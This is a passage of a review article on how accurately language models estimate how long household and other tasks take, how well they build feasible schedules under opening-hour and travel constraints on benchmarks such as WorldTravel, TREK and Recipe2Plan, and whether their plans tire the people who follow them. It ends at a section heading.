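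The agents had been working out the time from traces in the record, including program output such as "finished in 2.34s". The size of the effect is less certain, because removing these traces also removed the agents' own reasoning from the record, which may have deprived them of other useful information. Also, most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions. Without those, the typical error factors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

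Without timestamps, a model can use the amount of text to roughly estimate how much time has passed. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies of very different lengths and asked which reply in each pair had taken longer to generate. The models were right in 67% to 92% of cases, and in 93% to 100% when the prompt included the number of tokens. Wang and colleagues also told the models that the same model had written every reply at a constant speed, so the right answer was always the longer text. The result shows that models connect longer text with longer generation, a weaker claim than their conclusion that models can perceive the passage of time.

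They then added false timestamps that made the longer reply look quicker, and counted an answer as correct if it followed the timestamps. Accuracy ranged from 27% to 83% in the four models without a separate reasoning stage, and fell to between 13% and 49% when the prompt also contained token counts. The two reasoning models stayed at 94% or higher in both versions. This suggests that models with a reasoning stage can set aside a rule of thumb when they have an explicit record. They would need to do so for household tasks, where the length of an instruction is a poor guide to how long the task takes, as with the four-word instruction "Simmer for three hours."

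None of this shows that feedback would improve a model's next estimate. Garikaparthi ran a small test of this on GPT-5. After estimating and completing five tasks, the model received a message with the size of its error on one of them. It overestimated by an average factor of 13.2 on those five tasks and 2.3 on the next five. But the later tasks were different and may have been easier to judge, and individual estimates were still wrong by a factor of two to four. A fairer experiment would use the same tasks throughout and give feedback in a randomly chosen half of the sessions.

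In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested whether models use records of past delays when they have them. Twenty models played a manager deciding what percentage of the available time to allocate to a project. One version of the question gave no history, and the other included the percentage by which similar projects had overrun. If a model raised its allocation too little in the second version, the researchers counted this as the planning fallacy.

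The projects were fictional, so there was no true duration to compare with either answer. It is also unclear how much a model should have raised its allocation. One that chose 60% both times may have ignored the overruns or allowed for them from the start. The test suggested earlier, with a log of somebody's real Saturdays, would avoid this problem because researchers could check whether the log brought the model's estimates closer to the recorded times.

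### Missing facts about the person

A model can't allow for a 20-minute walk to the shop if it doesn't know where the person lives. This is clear without an experiment, but it doesn't show how much of the usual error comes from missing facts.

The closest measurement comes from a single home, where 39 sensors recorded one resident's everyday activities over 219 days. Doctorarastoo, Flanigan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Few-Shot Temporal Reasoning of LLMs for Human Activity Prediction*, had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, predict the resident's next activity and how long it would last. Its duration estimates were off by 39.6 minutes on average. When the prompt included one earlier example from the same home, the error fell to 34.9 minutes. Further examples did not clearly improve the duration estimates.

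The small improvement came from adding an example to a prompt that already described the resident and the layout of the rooms and listed the last three activities with their durations, so it doesn't show that personal facts matter little. The average error also appears to include predictions where GPT-4o mini named the wrong activity, which happened about half the time. If it predicted a short activity and the resident went to bed, the difference would count as an error in duration. This error wouldn't arise when someone asks for a schedule, because they have already told the model which tasks to include.

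The example may also have helped by calibrating the model's sense of scale. Doctorarastoo and colleagues suggest that a single example is enough to do this. If so, an example from someone else's home might have worked nearly as well.

Researchers could separate these explanations by timing several people doing the same chores, then having a model estimate one person's times using that person's own record, another person's record, or no record. If only the person's own record improves the estimates, the model is using facts about the individual. If both records improve them equally, the benefit comes mainly from having a realistic example of how long chores take.

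### How difficult a task sounds

A model might also judge how long a task takes by how hard it sounds. This would often work, because difficult tasks tend to take people longer, and the BRIDGE method for estimating human task times relies on a similar link. But the model could underestimate the time needed to sort a thousand holiday photos, which is easy but slow, and overestimate the time needed to let the air out of a radiator, which sounds technical but takes a few minutes.

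Garikaparthi looked for this habit by asking models which of two tasks would take them longer. They were almost always right on randomly chosen pairs, since one task often took two to four times as long as the other. In 11 of the 26 pairs in a harder set, the task rated more difficult was faster. For example, a task involving a legal document took 9.2 seconds, while writing an analogy, which was rated easier, took 19.7 seconds.

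GPT-5 answered only 2 of these 11 pairs correctly. Random guessing would give a score that low about 3% of the time, which suggests that something steered GPT-5 toward the wrong answers. However, GPT-4o got 6 right and the two small models got 5 each, about what guessing would produce. If all four models had guessed independently, there would have been about a 12.5% chance that at least one scored 2 or lower.

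Some of the pairs were also a poor test. In one, the tasks took 8.3 and 8.4 seconds, a difference that a slow network connection could easily reverse. In another, the listed time was 3.85 seconds for the "faster" task and 3.72 for the "slower" one. Garikaparthi ordered that pair by which task finished first in most of six runs.

Even if GPT-5's result is real, difficulty may not explain it. In these pairs, the harder task usually called for a short, structured answer, while the easier one called for open-ended writing, so GPT-5 might have misjudged how much it would write. Wang and colleagues found some support for a broader version of this idea. When their models justified a choice by a reply's content rather than its length, the choice was much less likely to be correct. But a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

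This cause is still conjecture for household tasks. Researchers could test it by asking a model to estimate the same job described in two ways, such as "bleed the radiator" and "let the air out of the radiator with its key". The work is identical, so if the technical wording consistently gets a longer estimate, the wording must be the reason. Researchers could then time pairs of chores in which the easier-sounding one takes at least twice as long, to avoid near-ties.

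### A pull toward typical values

The best evidence that models fall back on a typical duration comes from a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko. They had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rebuild computer programs without seeing the original code, and estimate before starting how many minutes each one would take. Both agents estimated roughly an hour and a half for most of the programs.

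| Agent | Average estimate (min) | Average actual time (min) | Estimates within a factor of 1.5 | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99 | 85 | 64% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 | 17.5 | 1% | 0.19 |

Both agents guessed nearly the same time for every task. Opus 4.8 looks far better at estimating because its work happened to take about an hour and a half on average, so its usual guess was often close. On its runs of under 25 minutes, its estimates were as far off as GPT-5.5's. A chatbot could seem reliable at home for the same reason, if most of a person's errands take about as long as its usual estimate.

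The pull can be written as a weighted average on a logarithmic scale:

log(estimate) = (1 − w) · log(typical time) + w · log(actual time)

The weight w is the slope β. At w = 1 the estimate depends only on the task, and at w = 0 every task gets the typical time. With a typical time of 90 minutes and w = 0.2, the estimate is 58 minutes for a ten-minute job and 2 hours and 12 minutes for a ten-hour job.

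In the later test with 222 tasks, Fable 5.1, Astra and Sol had slopes close to 1. The newer agents may be better at telling tasks apart, but the tasks also differed more obviously. Rebuilding one program looks much like rebuilding another, whereas an exam question is clearly shorter than a research project. An agent could give every exam question one typical time and every research project another, and still get a slope near 1 across all the tasks. Calculating the slope separately for each kind of task would show whether this happened. A household schedule could have the same fault if it allowed more time for cleaning than for posting a letter but gave every bathroom the same 30 minutes.

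Models show a similar pattern when they give ratings. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies that found models avoiding the extremes of a scale. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), scores from the model Qwen clustered near the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.82 against 1.43 for people. Gemini's main error was scoring lower overall, with an average of 2.66 against 3.51 for people, but it matched people's ordering better than Qwen did. Adding examples to the prompt reduced the clustering, but the downward shift was harder to correct. Ratings are only an analogy for time estimates, since a rating scale has a fixed middle and a duration doesn't.

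A model's estimates may stay close to typical values only because it lacks information, as with the shop at an unknown distance. Adding facts that should change the answer, such as the size of a bathroom and how long it took to clean last time, can test this. If the estimates then spread out to match the real times, missing information was the cause. If they barely change, the model is defaulting to typical values even when it has relevant facts.

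Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran a version of this test on the program-rebuilding tasks, with Claude Opus 5 and Sol. The agents made forecasts from the task description alone, then with the program's documentation, and then with tools for trying the program out. The extra information didn't consistently improve either agent's forecasts, and it made Sol's, which were already too long, even longer. This suggests that missing information isn't the main cause, at least for programs. But the documentation describes the work and doesn't include how long similar work took, which is the kind of fact most likely to help with a bathroom job.

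## Fitting tasks into the hours available

A model given the exact duration of every task would still have to arrange the tasks into a schedule. It would have to put them in order, allow for travel, schedule each visit during opening hours, avoid giving one person two jobs at once, and identify which jobs can run unattended.

Suppose someone has three errands to run on a Saturday and can leave home at 11:00. The pharmacy takes 10 minutes and closes at 12:30, the post office takes 10 minutes and closes at noon, and the supermarket takes 40 minutes and stays open all day. The pharmacy is 10 minutes from home, the supermarket 15 and the post office 20. The post office is 15 minutes from the pharmacy and 10 from the supermarket, and the pharmacy and supermarket are 20 minutes apart.

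| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy, post office, supermarket | Home at 12:50 |
| Post office, pharmacy, supermarket | Home at 13:10 |
| Post office, supermarket, pharmacy | Reaches the pharmacy at 12:40, too late |
| Pharmacy, supermarket, post office | Reaches the post office at 12:30, too late |
| Supermarket, post office, pharmacy | Reaches the post office at 12:05, too late |
| Supermarket, pharmacy, post office | Reaches the post office at 12:40, too late |

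All six orders contain the same 60 minutes of tasks, but only two are feasible. Going to the nearest remaining place each time happens to give the best order.

Now the person adds a 20-minute phone call at 11:00. The best order no longer works, because they would reach the post office at 11:55 and still be at the counter when it closes. Only the second order in the table remains feasible, so they can no longer go to the nearest place first. They get home at 13:30, 40 minutes later than before. The call also changes every start time and swaps the first two stops.

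With constraints like these, a choice made to satisfy one limits the options for satisfying the others. For example, a planner can't schedule the pharmacy visit without considering the post office.

The person also has a load of washing, which takes 90 minutes. If they start the machine just before leaving at 11:00, the cycle ends at 12:30 and takes almost none of their own time. If a model counts the wash as 90 minutes of the person's work and schedules it first, they leave at 12:30, after the post office has closed.

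Three errands can be done in only six orders, but eight can be done in 40,320. A model that writes the timetable from top to bottom sets the first stop before working out the last, unless it reasons about the whole plan beforehand.

### TravelPlanner and NATURAL PLAN

Researchers have mostly tested this skill on trip planning. In TravelPlanner, a test from 2024, an agent searches six travel databases and returns a multi-day plan. GPT-4 Turbo passed only 0.6% of the cases, according to *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces another travel test.

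Some systems now pass more than 90% of TravelPlanner's 180 validation cases. *TriFlow* (Chen, Suleiman and Chen, 2026) combined GPT-4o with programmed rules and passed 91.1%, including 80% of the hardest group. The rules build a workable outline, the model fills in the details, and a final stage checks the plan and corrects it in up to eight rounds. The paper also lists a system that passes 93.3% by handing the constraints to a solver. The validation cases don't seem unusually easy, since a system built on a small model in *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) passed about 53% of both these and the separate test cases.

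GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rules and checks around it probably account for most of TriFlow's gain. A person who asks a chatbot for a timetable may not have similar safeguards. TravelPlanner's tasks are also quite different from planning a day of errands. Its 13 checks cover things like the budget, room type, order of cities and whether restaurants repeat, but not opening hours or travel time between stops.

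NATURAL PLAN, also from 2024, has three tasks. In calendar scheduling, a model finds a time when several people can meet. In meeting planning, it plans how one person can travel to see friends who are each available only at certain times, which is similar to running errands before the shops close. In trip planning, it orders a set of cities linked by direct flights. In the original tests, every model scored below 5% on trips with ten cities.

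La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report scores for newer models working without extra tools, on 50 problems per task:

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 98.4% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the grading was inconsistent. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched the reference answer, and when it judged the same GPT-5.4 meeting plans three times, the success rate varied by 12 percentage points. That variation is far too small to explain the gap on trip planning.

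### The dispute over travel days

A sample problem in *NATURAL PLAN* (2024) asks for a 14-day trip with 5 days in Helsinki, 5 in Barcelona and 6 in Florence. The stays add up to 16 days. They fit because the reference answer counts each flight day twice, once for the city the traveller leaves and once for the city they reach:

length of trip = sum of the stays − number of flights

La Malfa and colleagues inspected the failures by hand and found that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 counted a travel day only for the city of departure. They consider the reference answers ambiguous, and unrealistic for long journeys. They don't say how GPT-5.4 counted travel days, but counting them the same way would explain why it scored 85.3% on meetings and 5.3% on trips.

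The official scoring accepts only one convention. *Object Aligner* (2026) reports that a plan counts as correct only if every stay matches the reference, in the same order. Calendar scheduling has a related problem. La Malfa and colleagues found questions with several valid meeting times but only one accepted answer, so some of the answers marked wrong there are correct too.

The models are still partly at fault on trips, though. If each travel day counts once, the sample trip needs 16 days and no valid plan exists. The excess equals the number of flights, which strongly suggests that a travel day should count for both cities. A model that missed this should at least have pointed out that the days don't fit. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) prints a model's reasoning on a six-city trip whose stays add up to 23 days in an 18-day holiday. The reasoning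 raises the possibility that "some cities can be visited same day as flight", which is the right idea.

Other versions of the problem state the rule outright, but models still make real errors. In an example from *SETS* (2025), the request specifies that arrival and departure days both count. The proposed plan goes from Paris to Athens, Santorini and Stockholm, and the dates add up. But it includes a flight from Santorini to Stockholm, and the list of flights has that route only in the opposite direction. Visiting Stockholm before Santorini would have solved the problem. *SETS* labels the plan a false positive, meaning a wrong answer accepted as right.

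Everyday requests can be just as ambiguous. "An hour at the gym" may or may not include travel time. If a model wrongly assumes that it does, the schedule will run late even if the arithmetic is correct.

### Linked constraints in WorldTravel

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldTravel*, designed a test around linked constraints. Published in February 2026, it has 150 sightseeing tasks in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence, with more than 15 constraints each on average. Some of these concern prices and hotels, but a plan is feasible only if it meets every constraint on time. Attractions have opening hours, minimum visit lengths and often fixed entry slots. For each pair of consecutive stops, the plan must also satisfy

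start of next visit ≥ end of current visit + travel time + arrival buffer

An arrival buffer allows time for things like a security check. A 10:30 museum entry can push lunch past noon and leave less time for the afternoon's plans, even though the museum and the restaurant are unrelated.

Agents looked up the facts either as text or as images of web pages. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) later added a score for ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro, which the table shows alongside three of the original results.

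| Model | Feasible plans, from text | Feasible plans, from images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.67% | 19.33% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 23.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.33% | 14.00% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.67% | 8.00% |

Five people with graduate-level education produced feasible plans about 78% of the time on a sample of 30 tasks. There seem to be no published scores for newer models such as GPT-6 or Claude Fable.

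A single broken time constraint makes the whole plan infeasible, so two-thirds of GPT-5.2's plans failed even though it broke only about 22% of the time constraints when working from text. This scoring is strict but realistic, since a traveller who misses a timed entry doesn't benefit much from being on time for lunch.

In two typical failures, one model scheduled a morning visit for a tour that runs only at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00, and another allowed two hours for an in-depth visit that needed four to five. Entry slots were the hardest constraint for every model.

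Wang, Yang and colleagues tested whether models fail because they can't find the facts. They took 30 tasks with five fixed-time activities each and supplied every opening hour, visit length and travel time in the prompt. GPT-5.2 produced feasible plans for 11 of the 30 tasks (36.67%), the same as when it had to look the facts up. A small benefit from supplying the facts might not have shown up in so few tasks, but most plans failed even with those facts, so missing information can't be the main problem.

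The 36.67% is also slightly above GPT-5.2's score on the full set, so having more fixed bookings doesn't seem to make a task harder for it. The total number of time constraints seems to matter more. These are the averages across the ten models working from text:

| Time constraints in the task | Feasible plans |
|---|---|
| 6–7 | 36.3% |
| 8–9 | 18.3% |
| 10–11 | 3.4% |
| 12 or more | 3.1% |

Success rates are bound to fall somewhat as constraints are added, because one error spoils a plan. But if every constraint had the same independent chance of being met, a 36.3% success rate with six or seven constraints would imply about 19% with ten or eleven. The actual rate is much lower, so extra constraints also seem to make the others harder to meet. Stronger models did better, and GPT-5.2's success rate stayed above 40% with up to nine constraints, then fell to 13.5% with ten or eleven.

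An ordinary Saturday is usually easier to plan than these problems. The designers deliberately blocked entry slots, often until only one valid plan remained, whereas most people can move the supermarket to the afternoon. The three errands above involve only two closing times and a few journeys. But an ordinary day with a dentist's appointment, a school pick-up, a delivery window and several shops could reach ten constraints.

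### Newer models on travel and opening hours

*TREK*, from July 2026, suggests that newer models have improved, although it's a different test and its bookings are less tightly linked. GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the 533 solvable trips. Most of the failures had nothing to do with timing. GPT-5.6 often missed needs that the request only implied, such as suitable facilities for a family with children. Its plans kept to opening hours and allowed enough travel time in 86.3% of cases, compared with 44.8% for the next best model on this measure.

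To schedule travel, the agents had a free tool that returned exactly the travel times used in the scoring, so they didn't have to know or calculate how far apart two places were. They only had to query the tool and leave a large enough gap. GPT-5.6 still failed the travel-time check on 13.3% of trips, and the weakest model failed on 93.8%.

Models can also leave out journeys altogether. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), missing transport between stops in the same city was the most common reason for an invalid plan, about ten times as frequent as other errors across four models. In a household schedule, the same mistake would put "pharmacy, 11:00–11:10" directly before "post office, 11:10–11:20".

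*LiveGeo* (November 2026) found that some models were much better at judging whether a trip was feasible than at planning it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.7 Flash both scored 97.1% on judging feasibility, but only about 19% to 21% on most measures of the route itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's results were more balanced. A chatbot may therefore be right that everything fits into the morning but still produce a timetable that doesn't work.

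### Cooking two dishes at once

Travel tests mostly put one activity after another, but a cook can chop vegetables while water boils. In *Haste Makes Waste*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test called Recipe2Plan from 65 pairs of real recipes. A model has to finish both dishes as quickly as possible, and it gets feedback from a simulated kitchen after each action. Some steps also have a time limit, such as adding an ingredient within a few minutes of the previous step.

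GPT-4o completed 90.8% of the pairs without these limits but only 21.5% with them, and that lower figure was still the best of the eight models tested. Its mistakes came from trying to save time. In one case it heated the oil at the start, before the ingredients were prepared, and left it on the heat long enough to risk a fire. A simple scheduling program that kept to every limit finished all 65 pairs, though GPT-4o saved slightly more time on the parts it did complete.

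A further experiment helps to explain the failures. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct list of constraints and told it to ignore speed. It completed 49.2% of the pairs, compared with 27.7% when it had the same list but was also aiming for a fast plan. A person planning a dinner could likewise ask for a plan that works before asking for a fast one.

In the second experiment, the prompt listed every action GPT-4o could start at each moment. The model chose more valid actions, but its success rate barely improved. Each action was allowed when the model took it, and the problems appeared several steps later.

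The results probably overstate how often a model would plan an ordinary dinner badly, because Wu and colleagues selected pairs of recipes where hurrying was likely to break a limit, and because GPT-4o is now an old model. Newer models may do much better, but no published results seem to show it.

### Schedules with hundreds of constraints

Scheduling problems from industry are much larger than a household's, but their durations are fixed and programs can check the answers exactly. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) rewrote 1,132 of these problems, including factory jobs, nurses' shifts and university timetables, in ordinary language. Thirteen models had to write a complete schedule without tools. GPT-5.5 produced a feasible schedule for 55.9% of the problems, Gemini 3 Flash Preview for 29.5%, and the average was 15.2%.

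The type of problem mattered as much as the size. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the factory problems, where each job passes through a series of machines, but only 4% of the hardest projects with shared resources. *ConstraintBench* (2026) found similar differences across six models. On average, 85.0% of their answers were feasible for choosing where to put facilities, but only 8.3% were for project planning. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on facilities but scored only 10% on vehicle routing, the industrial version of deciding what order to run errands in.

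Sharma and Sharma also changed how they presented the same problem. For five of the thirteen models, reordering the constraints changed the number they broke by more than chance would explain. Reordering alone did not affect GPT-5.5, but changing the order, wording and setting together lowered its feasibility rate on a matched set of problems from 84.0% to 61.5%. Putting the post office's closing time at the end of a long message instead of the beginning could conceivably produce a different plan, though nobody appears to have tested this with errands.

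A feasible schedule can still be a bad one. Among GPT-5.5's feasible schedules for the plainly worded problems, the typical one was only 4.3% worse than the best known solution, but a few were so inefficient that the average was 747% worse. A similarly inefficient errand plan would get someone to every shop on time but send them home after each one. Feasibility checks also don't measure how tiring a day would be.

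### Arithmetic, search and the durations supplied

Checking a timetable is mostly arithmetic. For each stop, the planner adds the travel time to the previous finish time and compares the result with the closing time. To find a timetable that works, the planner has to search, trying different orders and undoing early choices that cause trouble later.

The evidence suggests that search is the harder part. Models failed in WorldTravel when given all the facts, in TREK when given exact travel times, and in Recipe2Plan when given a list of permissible next steps. The Stockholm trip had correct dates but an impossible flight. But none of these tests completely separates the two skills, because a model may also overlook a constraint it has read or add two times incorrectly, and the final schedule doesn't always show which happened. For a few errands, an agent that can run code could avoid most of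 the difficulty by checking every possible order.

These tests don't show whether the durations are realistic, because the model plans with a given visit length and the scoring program checks the plan against the same figure. Halving every duration would make the puzzle easier and probably raise the models' scores, but the schedules would be useless to a real person.

WorldTravel takes its visit lengths partly from travellers' reviews and deliberately leaves out random delays. In Recipe2Plan, GPT-4o itself supplied the cooking times. Human annotators reviewed them for plausibility, and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced a similar spread of times, but nobody timed people cooking. In the simulated kitchen, every action also happens without delay or failure.

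In the errands example, the best order gets the person to the pharmacy at 11:10 and allows ten minutes there. If the visit really takes 30 minutes, the person arrives at the post office at 11:55 and can't finish before it closes. The plan would still pass a test that set the pharmacy visit at ten minutes.

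## The effort a schedule demands of a person

A schedule can have accurate durations and a workable order and still require too much effort from the person following it. Suppose someone has five one-hour tasks for a Saturday and wants an hour's rest. Carrying boxes to the attic, digging a flower bed and scrubbing the bathroom are demanding, while sorting the post and phoning a relative are light. Under a made-up rule, each demanding hour adds 3 points of tiredness, each light hour removes 1 and the hour's rest removes 2.

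| Hour from | First day | Tiredness after | Second day | Tiredness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Carry boxes | 3 | Carry boxes | 3 |
| 10:00 | Dig flower bed | 6 | Sort post | 2 |
| 11:00 | Scrub bathroom | 9 | Dig flower bed | 5 |
| 12:00 | Sort post | 8 | Rest | 3 |
| 13:00 | Phone relative | 7 | Scrub bathroom | 6 |
| 14:00 | Rest | 5 | Phone relative | 5 |

Both days have the same tasks, last six hours and end with tiredness at 5 points, but it peaks at 9 on the first day and 6 on the second. Someone who has to stop at 7 points would stop 20 minutes into the bathroom on the first day but finish everything on the second. If demanding work tires them more, at 4 points an hour, tiredness peaks at 9 even on the second day.

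### What a timetable leaves out

To tell these days apart, a planner needs to know how demanding each task is, how tiredness builds up, how quickly rest reduces it, and how all of this differs from person to person. A list of time slots contains none of this information. "11:00–12:00, dig flower bed" has the same form as "11:00–12:00, sort post", and swapping them breaks no constraint. A model can probably guess from the words that digging is harder, but it would also have to work out how tired the person already is by eleven.

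Research on fatigue supports treating effort separately from time. In *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction*, people reported 14% to 25% more fatigue in hard sessions of three computer tasks than in easy sessions. *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance* (Möller, 2022) discusses a day-long experiment in which people who did mentally demanding tasks had more glutamate, a chemical messenger, in one region at the front of the brain than people who did easier tasks.

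Fatigue also builds up over the day, as *The impact of rest breaks on subjective fatigue in physicians* found at a Vienna hospital. The doctors' breaks averaged 23 minutes. They felt less tired in the half hour after a break than in the hour before it, but the difference was gone 60 to 90 minutes later. They chose when to rest, so they may have taken breaks when the work was already easing.

Real recovery is probably less steady than in the example. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* describes slower recovery after a harder memory task. *Can Cognitive Activities during Breaks in Repetitive Manual Work Accelerate Recovery* found in an experiment that muscles recovered slightly less in later breaks. If housework is similar, grouping all the demanding tasks takes more effort than the point system suggests.

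People's limits also differ widely. In *Workplace factors that promote and hinder work ability and return to work*, people with long-term effects of COVID-19 described using most of their energy at work and having very little left at home. A model planning such a person's evening would need information about their workday, even though those hours aren't in the evening schedule.

### Tiring itineraries in Trip+

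Most research that measures effort in model-made plans concerns travel. In *Plan Your Travel and Travel with Your Plan*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a simulation called Travel-Sim, in which a model plays a traveller whose stamina changes with each event. Elderly travellers and families with babies have different stamina rules from young adults. In one simulated trip, an elderly couple reached Beijing after a long train journey, went sightseeing in the afternoon and skipped the planned hot-pot dinner because they were too tired. The dinner broke no constraint, so a feasibility check would have passed it.

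*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in June 2026. It has 153 conversations about trips in China, with a total of 570 user messages. Each conversation uses one of 11 types of traveller profile, such as a slow-paced senior, a family with a child or a student on a budget. The model sees the profile before planning, and it can include a preferred pace, walking limits and a need for rest. The model then looks up facts with search tools, writes an itinerary timed to the minute and revises it when the user's requests or the conditions change.

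A program checks whether each plan is feasible, meets the user's stated requirements and suits the profile. One of its rules for pace counts the attractions on the busiest day:

| Preferred pace | Full marks | Half marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Up to 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
| Moderate | Up to 4 | 5–6 | 7 or more |
| Dense | Up to 6 | 7–8 | 9 or more |

Plans for relaxed travellers also lose marks if a day lasts more than ten hours or has no rest period.

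Four models, one of them also among the 18 tested, then act as judges. Each plays the traveller, goes through the itinerary one activity at a time and gives ratings from 1 to 5 for physical comfort, surroundings (such as heat and crowds), schedule, budget and personal preferences. A 3 for physical comfort means "acceptable but visibly tiring or effortful". The ratings convert to a scale from 0 to 1:

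score = (average rating − 1) ÷ 4

The final figure is the median of the four judges' scores. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Feasibility | Stated requirements | Fit with profile | Simulated experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

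Feasibility here is the average share of checks passed, so 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the plans would work. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 18 models on simulated experience, but its score corresponds to an average rating of only 3.07. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lowest, with an average rating of 2.90.

Chen and colleagues looked more closely at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the strongest planner overall. It scored at least 0.95 on dates, hotels, party size and budget, but only 0.39 on comfort and pace. They found traveller fatigue in 97% of its plans and pacing problems, such as too little rest or tight connections, in 99%. They conclude that models tend to produce feasible but exhausting itineraries.

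The two percentages may make the plans sound worse than they are. The 50 itineraries that people checked by hand contained 1,825 activities, an average of more than 36 each, so if one tiring activity is enough for a plan to count, almost any trip would count. The one plan printed in full does not seem overpacked, with at most two attractions a day and more than two hours of hotel rest on each of the first three afternoons, though on one day the travellers spend 74 minutes in a taxi each way for a visit of under two hours. The judges also rate the last plan in each conversation, and by then the user may have asked for extra attractions.

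The 0.39 is stronger evidence because it comes from fixed rules rather than a model's judgment. But it also covers local travel and exposure to the weather, and Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves. They acknowledge that tourism research suggested what to measure but not which thresholds to use.

### Can a model judge how tired someone would be?

The judges in Trip+ infer tiredness from facts such as how long an activity lasts and who is travelling. Unlike Travel-Sim, Trip+ doesn't keep a running stamina level, so a judge might not account for the morning's walking when it rates the afternoon.

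The narrow range of scores is another reason for doubt. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored less than half as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on feasibility, but slightly higher on simulated experience. Perhaps better planners make equally tiring plans, but the judges may also rate nearly everything close to 3, since models often avoid the extremes of a scale. Averaging over five kinds of rating and many trips would narrow the range further.

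The judges ranked the 18 models in fairly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.65. People who reviewed the 50 itineraries found that 93% of the judges' ratings and reasons fitted the plan, the profile and the scoring guide. In one of the mistakes, a judge rated a schedule 2 for an early start because an activity began at 9:02. For Travel-Sim, Yang and colleagues report 92% agreement between human and model ratings of how well the plans suited the travellers. But the travellers in both tests were invented, so the ratings could not be compared with anyone's actual tiredness.

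People who have to carry out a plan may also judge it more harshly than people who only read it. In *The role of artificial intelligence in sports training*, coaches gave ChatGPT-4's weekly plans for elite swimmers average scores of 3.6 and 3.7, between "neutral" and "fairly effective". Swimmers gave them 2.8 and 3.1. The scores measure effectiveness rather than fatigue, but they show why a reader's approval is weak evidence that a plan is manageable.

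### What happens with real people

No published study appears to have measured how tired people become when they follow a language model's schedule for an ordinary day. In *PlanGlow* (2025), 24 students made study plans with three AI systems and rated them, but didn't follow the plans. PlanGlow's form has a question about how much time a student has each day but none about energy, and none of the 22 survey questions was about how tiring the plan would be.

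In *Can AI plan a typical student day?*, a writer for the student newspaper The Boar tried out a day planned by ChatGPT. The plan included up to eight hours of lectures and study between 9:00 and 22:30, with an hour for lunch and another for a walk. The writer found the plan generic but the breaks helpful, and recommends telling ChatGPT about energy levels. This is one person's experience, but it shows that models don't always leave out rest.

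Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2025), in *Having Lunch Now*, studied 12 graduate students who talked to a planning agent every morning and evening for two weeks. The students mostly made their own plans, and the agent often suggested breaks. Ten students took up its suggestions at least once. When one student had no time for a five-minute break between two meetings, the agent suggested a few deep breaths, which the student called "really beneficial". Another said that breaks "distracts me more than help". A third planned a short walk but explained that disabilities ruled out anything strenuous. The agent also suggested a "15-minute active break", which could therefore be rest for one student and an extra demand on another.

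Following a schedule can take effort, especially for people with attention difficulties. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *r/ADHD*, analysed 5,379 posts from an online forum about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). People wrote that planning tools often required the self-regulation they were meant to support, and that they blamed themselves when a tool stopped working. The posts concern planning tools in general, not only AI. In *Understanding phenomenological experiences of autistic inertia using online community discourse*, autistic people who struggle to start or switch tasks said that detailed plans helped, but that too many small steps could be overwhelming. A timetable with an entry every few minutes might therefore be too much for some of them, though it might help others.

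Some evidence is encouraging, but it concerns starting tasks more than managing a full day. Autistic users in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) said ChatGPT helped them get unstuck when they couldn't begin a task. In *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (2026), a software engineer with ADHD reported good experiences with an AI assistant, but was the only person with ADHD to evaluate it.

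Exercise is the one area where people have followed models' plans and researchers have measured the results. The review *Is generative artificial intelligence catalyzing a paradigmatic transformation in sport science?* describes three such studies, which suggest that the plans can improve strength, endurance and well-being. It also reports recurring faults in how models set exercise intensity and screen for health problems. Human planners can also ask too much. Six people interviewed for *Acceptance and trust in AI-generated exercise plans among recreational athletes* preferred an AI's half-marathon plan to an expert coach's, and one thought the coach's plan was only for people already fit enough to run the race.

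### Why a model might plan too much

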